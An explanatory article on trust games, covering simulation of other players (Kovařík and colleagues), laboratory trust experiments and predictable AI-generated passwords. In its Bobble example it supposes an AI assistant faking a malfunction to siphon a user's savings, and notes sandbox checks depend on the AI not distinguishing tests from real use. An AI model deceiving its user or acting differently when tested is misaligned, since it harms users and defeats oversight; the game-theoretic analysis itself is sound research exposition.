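# Trust Games and Privacy: Why Withholding Information Can Make Cooperation Possible

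## Trust games and what one player can learn about another

In game theory and experimental economics, a trust game is a simple model of a situation in which one person can gain by relying on another, who may then exploit that reliance. The first player, the trustor, decides whether to rely on the second, the trustee. If she does, the total to be divided grows, and the trustee chooses whether to share the gain or take it. Lending money and paying a stranger before the goods arrive both have this structure. Economists use the game to measure how far people trust each other. More recently, computer scientists have used it to study dealings with AI agents, whose behaviour others may be able to predict by reading or running their code.

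Trust often becomes easier as the players learn more about each other, since a trustor who knew exactly what the trustee was going to do would have an easy decision. But in some games the players cooperate only as long as one of them cannot find out a particular thing about the other. In these games, privacy is part of what makes cooperation possible. Privacy here means a limit on what one player can learn about another's choice, probabilities, past conduct or character.

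### Alice, Bob and his robot

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, use the example of a loan. Bob asks Alice for $100,000, with which he can make a profit of $40,000. He deals with her through a robot, which could just as well be a piece of software. Alice can walk out, and then nobody gains or loses anything. If she trusts Bob, the robot either cooperates and splits the profit, or defects and keeps her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

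| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

To predict what the players will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, Bob will reprogram it to defect, because he would then get 100 instead of 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she will walk out, because she would then get 0 instead of -100. After she walks out, Bob gets 0 whatever the robot would have done, so he can't gain by reprogramming it. Alice can't gain by going back to trusting it either, provided it is likely enough to defect.

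The robot may follow a mixed strategy, choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. If it cooperates with probability *p*, trusting it earns Alice 20*p* - 100(1 - *p*) on average, or 120*p* - 100. This reaches zero at *p* = 100/120, so she needs a cooperation probability of at least 83.3%, and a one-in-five chance of defection is too high. (Kovařík and colleagues print 83.5% in one place, but the fraction is the same.)

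Even with mixing, Alice walks out for certain in every equilibrium. If there is any chance that she will trust, Bob earns more on average from a robot that always defects than from any other, and against that robot she should walk out. Whether the robot picks its action before or after she decides makes no difference, because the action only affects the payoffs when she trusts.

The threshold depends on the stakes. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an earlier game by the economist David Kreps that pays both players 10 if the trustee honours trust, and pays the trustor -5 and the trustee 15 if he abuses it. The trustor needs only a one-in-three chance that he will honour her trust. But a selfish trustee still prefers 15 to 10, so she still stays out.

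This is frustrating because both players can see a better outcome. Moving from 0 each to 20 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off, and a strict one because both players gain. Bob misses out on the 20 because he is free to defect.

He could get it back through commitment, which means fixing his strategy in advance so that Alice can see it and respond. If Bob had to commit to a single action, he would pick cooperation, and Alice would trust him. If he can commit to probabilities, he may be tempted to cooperate with probability exactly 5/6, which leaves Alice indifferent between trusting and walking out. If she trusts him anyway, he expects 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 100, or about 33.3, and she expects nothing. A commitment that Alice can see and believe is enough to get her to trust, but it doesn't guarantee her a share of the gain.

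### What people do with real money

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the version of the trust game now used in laboratories, calling it the investment game. The trustor and trustee each started with $10. The trustor could send any part of her $10 to the anonymous trustee, the experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee then decided how much to return. Each pair played once, under a double-blind procedure that hid who had made which decision even from the experimenters. This design removed the usual reasons a selfish player might have for handing over money, such as a reputation to protect, a contract, or the threat of punishment.

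If the trustor sends *M* dollars and gets *k* back, she ends with 10 - *M* + *k* and the trustee with 10 + 3*M* - *k*. The trustee gains nothing by returning money, so keeping everything is his dominant strategy, the best choice for him whatever she sends. A trustor who works this out should send nothing. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015) set out this argument in *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies*, a replication and extension of the experiment.

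Almost nobody played that way. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook summary of the 1995 study, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something. The average was $5.16, and five people sent the full $10. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. On average, trustors ended up 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later studies found such losses too.

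Some people send money out of generosity rather than trust, especially when the experimenter triples the gift. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a test in which the economist James Cox compared the ordinary game with a version in which the recipient could not send anything back. People gave $3.63 on average in that version and $5.97 in the ordinary one. Expecting a return therefore seems to increase how much people send, but well over half of the amount sent may not have depended on that expectation. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent also depends significantly on features of the design, such as whether the partner is simulated.

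*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, offers a closer parallel to Alice's threshold. In their game, the trustor either keeps $5 or hands it over. Money handed over grows to $20, and the trustee returns either $10 or nothing. A trustor who cares only about her average winnings needs at least a 50% chance of getting the $10 back. The researchers asked participants how likely their partner was to pay, and separately what chance of winning they would want before staking $5 to win $10 in a lottery. In one study, participants put the chance that their partner would pay at 45% but wanted a 62% chance of winning the lottery. In another, they gave figures of 59% and 75%. Based on their own answers, only 30% of participants should have trusted their partner, yet 64% did in the first study and 56% in the second.

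Dunning and colleagues explain the gap by a social norm against implying that a stranger is dishonest. In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) doubt that trusting can be a general norm, because consistent trustors would be easy to exploit and third parties do not punish people who decline to trust. By contrast, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which people demanded better odds before relying on a person than before taking an equivalent lottery, apparently because betrayal hurts more than bad luck. The two results are in tension, but both suggest that people weigh more than the odds. An equilibrium computed from money alone is therefore a good guide to the incentives, but it won't reliably predict what a particular stranger will do.

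### Looking before trusting

Alice's problem changes if she can examine the robot first. Kovařík and colleagues use "simulation" to mean learning another player's strategy before acting, by running or analysing that player's program or by any other form of prediction. Alice is the simulator and Bob is the simulated player, because the robot carries out his strategy. Simulation usually takes effort, so the simulator pays a simulation cost, *c*, which is $2,000 in their example. Alice then makes her best reply to the strategy she has learned.

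How much Alice learns depends on the type of simulation. Suppose she plays rock-paper-scissors against a robot that uses a random number generator to play each move a third of the time. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals these probabilities but not the result of the draw, so it doesn't help her. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the exact action the robot will take, including the result of any random draw, so she wins every time.

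Randomising protects a player only if the other player can't learn the result. Suppose Bob has three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and he picks one at random himself before Alice simulates it. Both kinds of simulation then reveal what he will play, because the robot he picked has no randomness left.

The same distinction matters for the loan. Suppose for now that looking is free and the robot's behaviour is fixed, with an 80% chance of cooperating. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns this probability, which is below her threshold, so she walks out and both get nothing. With the finer information from pure-strategy simulation, she trusts the robot exactly when it is about to cooperate, and each of them earns 16 on average.

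At 90% cooperation, Alice and Bob have opposing interests in how much she can see. If she knows only the odds, she trusts, and expects 8 while Bob expects 28. If she can see the action itself, she avoids every defection and they expect 18 each, so she gains 10 and Bob loses 10. He might well choose a different robot if he knew how closely she could look.

### Four things to learn about a partner

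If Alice learns which action the robot will take, as in pure-strategy simulation, she faces no risk, but if she learns only the probabilities of its actions, she still doesn't know which one it will take. An experiment by Kim Fairley and colleagues, described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, put people in the second situation. The trustors knew that they would meet one of four trustees whose choices were already fixed, and they decided in advance how much to send for each possible number of trustees who had chosen to pay back. A trustor who knows that three of the four will pay back knows the exact odds but may still meet the one who won't.

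A record of past games is a different kind of information. Berg and colleagues tested a collective record in a second treatment, where they showed new players a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. EconPort gives the results for the 28 new pairs. Trustors sent hardly more than before, $5.36 on average, but the average payback rose to $6.46, so trusting earned $1.10 on average, whereas before it had lost 50 cents. The evidence for the rise in paybacks is weak, since it was significant only at the 10% level. Jiang and colleagues passed such histories through a chain of five sessions and examined whether behaviour became more uniform. They found weaker and more mixed patterns than in the 1995 data. A record can also cover just one person's behaviour. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, covers experiments in which participants meet the same partner several times,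 so that reputations can form.

Finally, a player may learn about the partner's type, a fixed character or set of preferences that other players may not know. In a lending game by Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, also covered by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, a borrower of unknown type deals with several lenders. Past repayments give the lenders some evidence of the borrower's type but don't settle it, because a selfish borrower can also have reasons to repay. A partner's type also doesn't always determine the action. Even someone who knew Bob's preferences perfectly could not predict what a randomising robot would choose.

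The usual argument for openness applies to all four. As Krueger and colleagues point out, untrustworthy people have an incentive to hide that they are untrustworthy, and a trustor who can recognise them avoids them. Trustworthy people also benefit from openness, because strangers tend to underrate them. In the studies by Dunning and colleagues, trustors put the chance of repayment at 45% and 59%, but 79% and 90% of trustees honoured their trust. Raising trustors' expectations led them to trust more and to profit from it. On those figures, both sides were losing money because trustors underestimated trustees.

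Free information never hurts someone deciding alone, on average, because she can always ignore it. In a game it can hurt her, because the other player knows that she can look and may change what he does or refuse to play. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove that, as one would expect, being able to simulate a partner helps to establish trust in a broad class of trust games. It does so in an equilibrium where the trustor sometimes simulates him and sometimes trusts blindly. They also find games in which simulation helps only the simulator, helps only the simulated player, or leaves both strictly worse off, for instance when a player who can predict a partner's actions can also guess the password that protects his money.

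## The password game, in which cooperation depends on a secret

The password example comes from what Kovařík and colleagues call the Joint Project game. Alice proposes that she and Bob start a business together. If he accepts, the business succeeds and they earn 100 each. Bob then puts his profit in a savings account and protects it with a four-letter password of his choice. Alice can leave the account alone or try to steal the money with one guess at the password.

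If she guesses right, she gets 200 and Bob gets -10, because he loses his profit and the other opportunities he gave up for the project. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which counts as -999, and Bob gets 123, more than he earns from an honest partner. The paper's only explanation for this higher payoff is a citation to an article on schadenfreude, the pleasure people take in someone else's misfortune.

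| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bob refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Bob accepts, Alice leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Bob accepts, Alice guesses right | 200 | -10 |
| Bob accepts, Alice guesses wrong | -999 | 123 |

The paper gives no payoffs for refusal. Zero for each player is a natural assumption, since nobody has then gained or lost anything.

Bob is the trustor in this game, as Alice was in the loan. He takes the risk, and the player who could exploit him may be able to look.

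Suppose first that Bob picks the password at random and Alice can't find out anything about it. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so if she guesses, she will almost certainly go to jail. She does better by leaving the account alone and keeping her 100. Bob can work this out, so he accepts.

Without simulation, the players cooperate in every equilibrium. If Alice were at all likely to guess some particular password, Bob would choose a different one, and her guess would fail. Bob never gains by refusing, because with so many passwords he can always find one that she is very unlikely to try.

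If Alice can use pure-strategy simulation, she learns Bob's exact password and can steal without risk. Once Bob has accepted, simulating and stealing earns her 200 minus the simulation cost *c*, which beats the honest 100 whenever *c* is below 100. Bob expects to end up with -10, which is worse than the 0 he gets by declining, so he turns the project down. Each of them loses the 100 they would have earned if Alice had been unable to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues point out that both players would prefer simulation to be prohibitively expensive.

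### What happens as looking gets cheaper

Bob can't always refuse in equilibrium, because in the model Alice has to pay to look, and she pays before she knows whether he has accepted. If he always refused, she would be wasting her money and would stop looking, so he could safely accept. If he always accepted, she would always look. Both therefore have to randomise in equilibrium. The paper doesn't give the probabilities, but they follow from its payoffs once refusal is worth 0.

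Suppose Bob accepts with probability *a*. If Alice looks, she earns 200 when he has accepted and 0 when he hasn't, and pays *c* either way, for an average of 200*a* - *c*. If she doesn't look and leaves the account alone, she averages 100*a*. She is willing to randomise only if the two averages are equal, which requires *a* = *c*/100.

Bob also has to be indifferent between accepting and refusing. If Alice looks with probability *s*, accepting earns him -10 when she looks and 100 when she doesn't. His average payoff is 100 - 110*s*, which equals the 0 he gets from refusing when *s* = 10/11, or about 91%.

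At a cost of 7, the project starts only 7% of the time. Even when it starts, Alice has usually looked, and she robs him. They complete an honest project in just 0.6% of cases.

| Simulation cost | Bob accepts | Alice looks | Honest project | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 91% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 7% | 91% | 0.6% | 7 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 91% | 4.5% | 50 | 0 |
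| 99 | 99% | 91% | 9% | 99 | 0 |
| Above 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 |

When the cost of looking falls, Alice looks just as often as before, because her rate of looking has to keep Bob indifferent and the cost doesn't affect his payoffs. Instead, Bob accepts less often. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that as the cost changes, the simulator's behaviour stays the same and the simulated player's behaviour changes in proportion, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium jumps. They also prove that whenever a simulator looks only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. Here, looking gains Alice an extra 100 whenever Bob has accepted, so it is worth 100*a* on average, which equals *c*.

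Alice's average payoff also equals *c*, so she does better when spying is expensive. Bob gets nothing on average at any cost below 100, and then his payoff jumps to 100.

These figures depend on Alice having to pay before she knows Bob's answer. If she could wait until he had accepted, she would look every time as long as the cost *c* was below 100, since 200 - *c* would then be more than 100. Bob would then always refuse, and the project would never start. When Alice has to pay first, she risks wasting the fee if Bob refuses, and only this risk keeps her from looking every time.

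### How secret the password has to be

Bob's password can be partly predictable and still protect him. Suppose Alice has some information about it, such as his habits or a glimpse of the keyboard, and her best guess is right with probability *q*. Guessing earns her 200*q* - 999(1 - *q*) on average, which is more than the 100 she gets for being honest only if *q* is above 1099/1199, or about 91.7%. If Alice knew that Bob used the same favourite password nine times out of ten, she would still leave the account alone, because guessing it would earn her only about 80 on average.

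The threshold is high because jail is so much worse than honest work. If Alice lost only the 100 she had already earned when she guessed wrong, she would start guessing at a 50% chance of success. If she lost nothing, any chance of success would tempt her, and she could keep trying until she got in. A four-letter password gives little protection against repeated guessing. Bob has fewer than half a million to choose from, and *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the cybersecurity company Irregular, estimates that an attacker could make about a million guesses within seconds. Bob's money is safe mainly because Alice gets only one guess and is punished if it is wrong.

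Unlike a clue, a leak gives Alice the whole password. Suppose this happens with a known probability *r*, but Bob can't tell whether it has happened. Alice steals whenever she has the password, so accepting earns Bob 100(1 - *r*) - 10*r* on average, or 100 - 110*r*. He still accepts as long as *r* is below 10/11, or 90.9%. This threshold equals Alice's rate of looking, because Bob's payoff is the same whether she got the password by spying or by luck.

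A note that narrows the password down to two equally likely candidates and a leak that has an even chance of revealing it both give Alice, before she sees what she will learn, a 50% chance of guessing correctly. With the note, she is never confident enough to guess, and both players earn 100. With the leak, she steals half of the time, which lowers Bob's average to 45 and raises hers to 150, though he is still better off joining than refusing. Alice steals only if she is sure enough when she decides, so Bob's decision to join depends on how often she will be that sure.

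The project can therefore go ahead even if Bob loses a good deal of privacy. Pure-strategy simulation prevents it because Alice can learn Bob's secret with certainty whenever she considers it worthwhile. Unlike a leak with a fixed probability, simulation becomes more attractive to Alice as Bob becomes more willing to join.

Bob's threshold for leaks also depends on how much he would lose to theft. If a theft left him with -100 instead of -10, he would join only when the chance of a leak was below 50%.

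### Adding a password to other games

In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues generalize the example by showing how to add a password to other games. They start with any game that has an opt-out, a move that lets either player end the game with fixed baseline payoffs. The baseline has to be worse for both players than every outcome they can reach by playing. Alice and Bob play this game as usual, but at the end Bob has to put everything he has earned above his baseline, an amount *x*, into an account. He protects the account with one of three passwords.

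If Alice leaves the account alone, nothing changes. If she guesses right, she gains *x* + 1 and Bob loses *x* + 1. If she guesses wrong, she loses 2(*x* + 1) and Bob loses nothing. The paper explains the extra 1 as Alice feeling smug and Bob feeling sad. It also ensures that stealing is always worth at least 1 to Alice, even if the account is almost empty, and that a robbery always leaves Bob exactly 1 below his baseline, however well the game went for him.

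As long as Alice can't see Bob's password, three possible passwords are enough to protect the account. If Bob picks one at random and Alice guesses, she gains *x* + 1 a third of the time and loses 2(*x* + 1) the rest of the time, for an average loss of *x* + 1.

With pure-strategy simulation, Kovařík and colleagues prove that Bob opts out with probability at least 1 - *c* in every equilibrium if *c* is small. The argument resembles the calculation for the startup. Suppose Bob takes part with probability greater than *c*. Looking lets Alice steal whenever he does, and each theft is worth at least 1, so on average she gains more than the fee and will look every time. But then Bob ends up below his baseline whenever he takes part, so he would do better to opt out, contradicting the assumption.

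In the Joint Project game, Bob accepted with probability *c*/100 because a theft gained Alice 100. The general result assumes only that a theft gains her at least 1, so its upper limit on how often Bob takes part is often too high. In a game where both players earn 50 if they play and 0 if either opts out, a theft gains Alice 51, so Bob takes part with probability *c*/51. At a cost of 0.1, the general result implies that he opts out at least 90% of the time, but he actually opts out 99.8% of the time.

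Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't cause this problem. Learning that all three passwords are equally likely doesn't help Alice guess, so she has no reason to use it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that adding the password stage and allowing Alice to use mixed-strategy simulation preserves every equilibrium of the original game. They use this contrast to construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation makes better outcomes possible for both players but pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

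In the loan example, a robot that randomised could sometimes cheat Alice even after she had examined it. Here the same unpredictability protects an honest player, as long as the robot makes the random draw itself and Bob doesn't make it beforehand.

The recipe works only if opting out is worse than every other outcome, including being cheated. Walking out of the loan doesn't qualify, because Alice gets 0 from it and -100 from being cheated. To use the recipe on the loan, one has to add a more painful way of leaving. Bob then chooses this exit only because the recipe guarantees that the theft would leave him even worse off. The result proves that cooperation can be made to depend on a secret in a wide range of games, but it is little evidence of how often real dealings have this structure.

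### Passwords that only look random

If Bob's robot is an AI agent, it may not pick its password as randomly as the theory assumes. Irregular tested this in early 2026 by asking several language models for a password, each time in a new conversation. In 50 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords and gave one 16-character password 18 times. Popular password-strength checkers had rated one of its passwords as excellent. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the same letter. Irregular also raised Claude's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to the highest setting allowed, and the most common password still came up twice in ten runs.

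Asking a model the same question many times is a rough form of mixed-strategy simulation, and in this game a thief can use the probabilities this reveals.

In the Joint Project game, a guess with a 36% chance of success would lose Alice 567 on average, and she would need to be right 91.7% of the time to prefer guessing. Without the threat of jail, the same password would be useless, because an attacker with 30 free attempts could try every password that came up in Irregular's 50 runs.

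AI agents that can run commands on a computer can easily solve this problem by calling a standard program that generates secure random passwords, but Irregular found that they don't do so reliably. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used such a program when asked to "generate" a password, but was less likely to when asked to "suggest" one. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, experts have urged people to replace any AI-generated passwords they already use.

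### Whether the looking or the theft does the harm

The startup goes ahead if Alice can't look at the password or can't steal with it. If the bank paid out only to Bob in person, the password would be worthless to Alice and she wouldn't pay to see it. If she could steal but couldn't look, she would have to guess one password out of 456,976. Looking does harm here only because it gives Alice something she can use against Bob.

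The example also understates the value of looking, because Bob has no way to cheat Alice and she has nothing to check. In the loan, she had a good reason to examine the robot. A more realistic partnership would probably include both a reason to look and a secret to protect. Alice might want to know whether Bob will do his share of the work, and the code that could tell her might also contain his password. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their model treats simulation as capturing every part of the other agent, which means Alice can't see Bob's intentions without also seeing his secrets.

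For simulation to hurt both players, a theft must also leave Bob worse off than if he had never joined. If a theft left him with 10 instead of -10, he would always accept, even knowing that Alice would rob him. Alice would then simulate him every time at any cost *c* below 100 and earn 200 - *c*, so simulation would hurt Bob but benefit Alice.

Yet looking can do harm without any theft. In another example from the 2023 paper, the Commitment Game, Alice chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. Alice's payoff comes first:

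| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

For any given reply from Alice, Bob gets more from Left than from Right. If Alice can't look at his move, he therefore plays Left, she replies with Down, and she gets 2. If she can look for free, there is a second equilibrium in which she looks and Bob plays Right, because he knows she will see his move and reply with Up. He then gets 2 instead of 1, and she gets 1 instead of 2. Alice is worse off, even though nothing was stolen and she chose to look, because Bob now chooses with her reply in mind.

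Bob gains from being visible in the Commitment Game, but it hurts him in the Joint Project game because what Alice sees also gives her access to his account.

### Contracts, locks and promises

A contract could make the startup possible again without stopping Alice from looking at the password. In the original game, the law punishes her only for a wrong guess, presumably because someone who enters the right password looks like the owner of the account. Suppose a court could also prove the theft afterwards, with probability *d*, and send her to jail. Stealing would then earn her 200 - 1199*d* on average. If *d* is above 8.3%, this is less than the 100 she would earn honestly, even if looking is free. The threshold is low because the punishment is so severe. Above it, Alice would have no use for the password, and Bob could safely accept.

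Compensation alone would work less well. An insurer that covered Bob's loss of 10 and paid him a little extra would get him to join, but Alice would still rob him whenever looking cost less than 100, and the insurer would keep paying.

A longer password doesn't help, because pure-strategy simulation reveals forty letters as easily as four. Bob needs protection that depends on something outside the code that Alice can run. He could draw the password from a physical source of randomness after she has looked, or the bank could ask for a second key that he keeps elsewhere. He could also change the password afterwards. In discussing the limits of simulation, Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side may supply fake source code or alter it after sharing it. That would let Bob cheat in the loan, but in the Joint Project game, changing only the password would protect him without depriving Alice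 of anything she needs. Cryptographic methods could also let him prove that he will cooperate while keeping the rest of his code hidden.

The weakest fix is for Alice to promise not to look. Once Bob has accepted, breaking the promise gains her 100 - *c*, so a selfish Alice would break it whenever *c* is below 100. A promise not to steal has the same problem. The model rules out such promises because a simulator in it always makes her best reply to what she has learned. Kovařík and colleagues admit that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

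Real people sometimes keep their promises, and it wouldn't take many honest ones to change Bob's decision. Suppose some possible partners would never steal, the others would always look and steal, and Bob can't tell them apart. He gains on average by accepting if more than one in eleven is honest, so he would refuse only if he were almost sure that his partner was a thief. The trustees in the experiments by Dunning and colleagues were honest far more often than one time in eleven, although they weren't deciding about the profits of a company.

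If Alice is one, she needs a way to make her promise binding. She could give up her copy of Bob's code or let someone else control access to it. Bob could also raise the cost of looking by making the code harder to analyse. These measures would be a mistake in the loan, because looking protects the player who takes the risk. In the Joint Project game, Alice should welcome them even if she cares only about her own payoff. When looking costs 7, she gets 7 on average if she is able to look and 100 if she isn't, so she should be willing to pay up to 93 to lose that ability.

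## When being able to check a partner creates trust

In the Joint Project game, Alice looks at Bob's code and finds something she can use against him. In the main example in the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is the one at risk. She has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and siphon off both her savings and the profit.

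Trusting the AI is worthwhile for Alice only if it cooperates at least 80% of the time. As with Bob's loan, she walks out in every equilibrium.

To win her over, Bobble shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and learn exactly what it is going to do. This is pure-strategy simulation, and it gives her a third option. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

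| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
| Alice looks first | 18, 25 | -7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If she looks and finds that the AI is about to defect, she walks out and loses only the fee. This assumes that the AI can't tell the sandbox from the real job, or at least can't act on the difference. Kovařík and colleagues admit that this may be hard to achieve as AI agents become more capable.

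### Why Bobble still cheats sometimes

Ideally, Alice would always look and Bobble would always cooperate, which would give them 18 and 25. But if Bobble always cooperates, Alice loses 7 each time she looks, only to confirm what she already expected. She would do better to trust blindly, and then Bobble would do better to cheat. Both players therefore have to randomise in any equilibrium in which Alice looks.

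Suppose the AI defects with probability *d*. Trusting blindly earns Alice 25(1 - *d*) - 100*d* on average, or 25 - 125*d*. Looking first earns her 25(1 - *d*) - 7, or 18 - 25*d*. She is willing to randomise only if these two averages are equal, which requires *d* = 7/100.

Bobble, the AI, gets 25 from cooperating whether or not Alice looks. Cheating earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she looks. If she trusts blindly with probability *t*, Bobble is indifferent when 150*t* = 25, so *t* = 1/6. Alice therefore looks five times out of six, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gets 16.25 and Bobble gets 25. If she couldn't look, both would get nothing.

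Alice catches a dishonest AI in 5.8% of cases and loses her savings in 1.2%. On average, she earns 8.75 less than the 25 she would earn with a partner she could trust completely. She pays 5.83 of this to the programmer for checking, about twice what she loses to cheating. The cheating losses are 1.75 in profit that an honest AI would have made and 1.17 in stolen savings.

Looking at the programmer's report is again worth exactly what it costs. When the AI is going to cooperate, the report makes no difference, because Alice would have trusted the AI anyway. When it is going to defect, which happens 7% of the time, the report saves her 100, so looking is worth 7 on average. If Bobble cheated any more often, up to the 20% at which Alice would no longer trust blindly, she would look every time and Bobble would never gain by cheating. If it cheated less often, she would never look and it would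 always gain by cheating.

At the same cost, Bob joined the startup 7% of the time. The two figures match because looking gained Alice 100 each time Bob joined, and it saves her 100 each time Bobble cheats. As looking gets cheaper, the behaviour that makes it worthwhile has to become rarer, so Bob joined the startup less often and Bobble cheats less often.

| Simulation cost | AI defects | Alice looks | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
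|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 19 | 19% | 83% | 1.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | 20% or more | 0% | 0 | 0 |

As in the startup example, a lower cost doesn't make Alice look more often. She would look less often only if Bobble's payoffs changed. If an honest deal earned Bobble 75 rather than 25, she would need to look only half the time.

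Alice gains from every reduction in the cost of checking, but Bobble gets 25 at any cost below 20, so it has little reason to lower the cost further by making its code more readable. Kovařík and colleagues find that, in general, the simulated player's payoff stays constant between the costs at which the equilibrium jumps.

Philosophers discuss a similar case called Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he foresees that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this literature usually treats the behaviour of the predictor, here the driver, as fixed. A driver who always looks gives the traveller a reason always to pay. But Alice decides whether looking is worth the money, which leaves room for cheating.

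The ability to look doesn't guarantee trust either, because the old equilibrium still exists. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, looking would reveal a profitable deal at most 28% of the time. Her average gain would be at most 7, so she leaves without looking. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change.

Paying Alice to look would remove this bad equilibrium. She would then look every time, and Bobble would do best by always cooperating. But Kovařík and colleagues (2024) doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless job and keep some of the money.

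### Generalised trust games

The Bobble example is what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalised trust game. If the player who might be simulated had to commit to a single action, he would choose the one that worked out best for him given the other player's best reply. A game is a generalised trust game if every outcome of such a commitment is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the original game. Bobble's game meets this condition because Bobble would commit to cooperating, Alice would trust Bobble, and each would get 25 instead of nothing.

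Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any generalised trust game, pure-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without it, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The proof needs the technical condition that when the simulator has two equally good replies to an action, the other player is indifferent between them.

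In most cases, the new equilibrium looks like the one with Bobble. The simulated player usually takes the action he would have committed to, and the simulator either simulates him or replies blindly as if he had taken it. Some other action must leave him better off when she replies blindly, because otherwise cooperation would have been an equilibrium without simulation, which the definition rules out. That action must also leave him worse off when she simulates him, or he would have committed to it instead.

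Some rate of looking therefore leaves him exactly indifferent between giving in to temptation and resisting it, however much the other player loses by looking. He gives in just often enough to make looking worthwhile. As the loss from looking approaches zero, so does the rate of cheating, and both players do almost as well as they would have with a visible commitment.

The proof handles games with several equally good commitments separately, and the results in these games can be even better. One variant of the trust game has two incompatible ways to cooperate. Alice and her partner get 25 each if they choose the same way and -999 each if they don't.

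If her partner picks one of the two at random, Alice looks every time, as long as looking costs less than 25. She now has a reason to look even when she doesn't suspect her partner, so she keeps looking though her partner is honest, and her partner never gains by cheating. If looking costs 7, she gets 18 instead of 16.25.

The theorem doesn't cover every game in which looking helps. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so this isn't a generalised trust game. But both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because neither hunter will go after the stag without expecting the other to help. If one hunter were paid to look at the other's choice, the other would choose the stag, knowing that the first would do the same, and the hare equilibrium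 would disappear.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide, for an arbitrary game, whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one. Computer scientists therefore don't expect to find a method that is fast for every large game. But if the payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences, and simulating takes only a little off the simulating player's payoff, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

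The guarantee also depends on Alice learning the action itself. It can fail if she learns only the odds. In the loan, Bob's best reply to a partner who looked at the odds would be a robot that cooperates exactly five times out of six. Trusting that robot earns Alice nothing on average, so she wouldn't pay to look.

### Who is exposed to whom

The Joint Project game fails the test for a generalised trust game. If Bob had to commit to his whole plan in full view, including his password, he would refuse to join, because if he joined, Alice would steal his money and leave him with -10. Both would then get 0, whereas they earn 100 each without any commitment. A visible commitment therefore makes both players worse off, unlike in Bobble's game, where both benefit from it.

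With Bobble, Alice's own money is at risk, so looking helps her avoid a theft, but in the startup the money at risk is Bob's, and looking could help Alice steal it.

The formal test also covers games in which nobody can steal anything. In the Commitment Game from the previous section, the ability to look can lower Alice's payoff from 2 to 1. The game isn't a generalised trust game, because Bob's best visible commitment, Right, helps him and hurts her.

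Alice's original equilibrium, in which she doesn't look and gets 2, is fragile when looking is free. If there is any chance that Bob will play Right by mistake, she can only gain by looking. But if she always looks, Bob prefers Right. Paying her to look makes things worse, because it removes the equilibrium she prefers.

Making Alice pay a small cost to look doesn't remove the bad outcome. At a cost of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which Alice looks half of the time and plays Up without looking the other half, while Bob plays Right 90% of the time. She averages 0.9, less than she gets when looking is free and Bob plays Right. Her original equilibrium also exists at this cost, so being able to look doesn't have to hurt her, but she would be safer without it.

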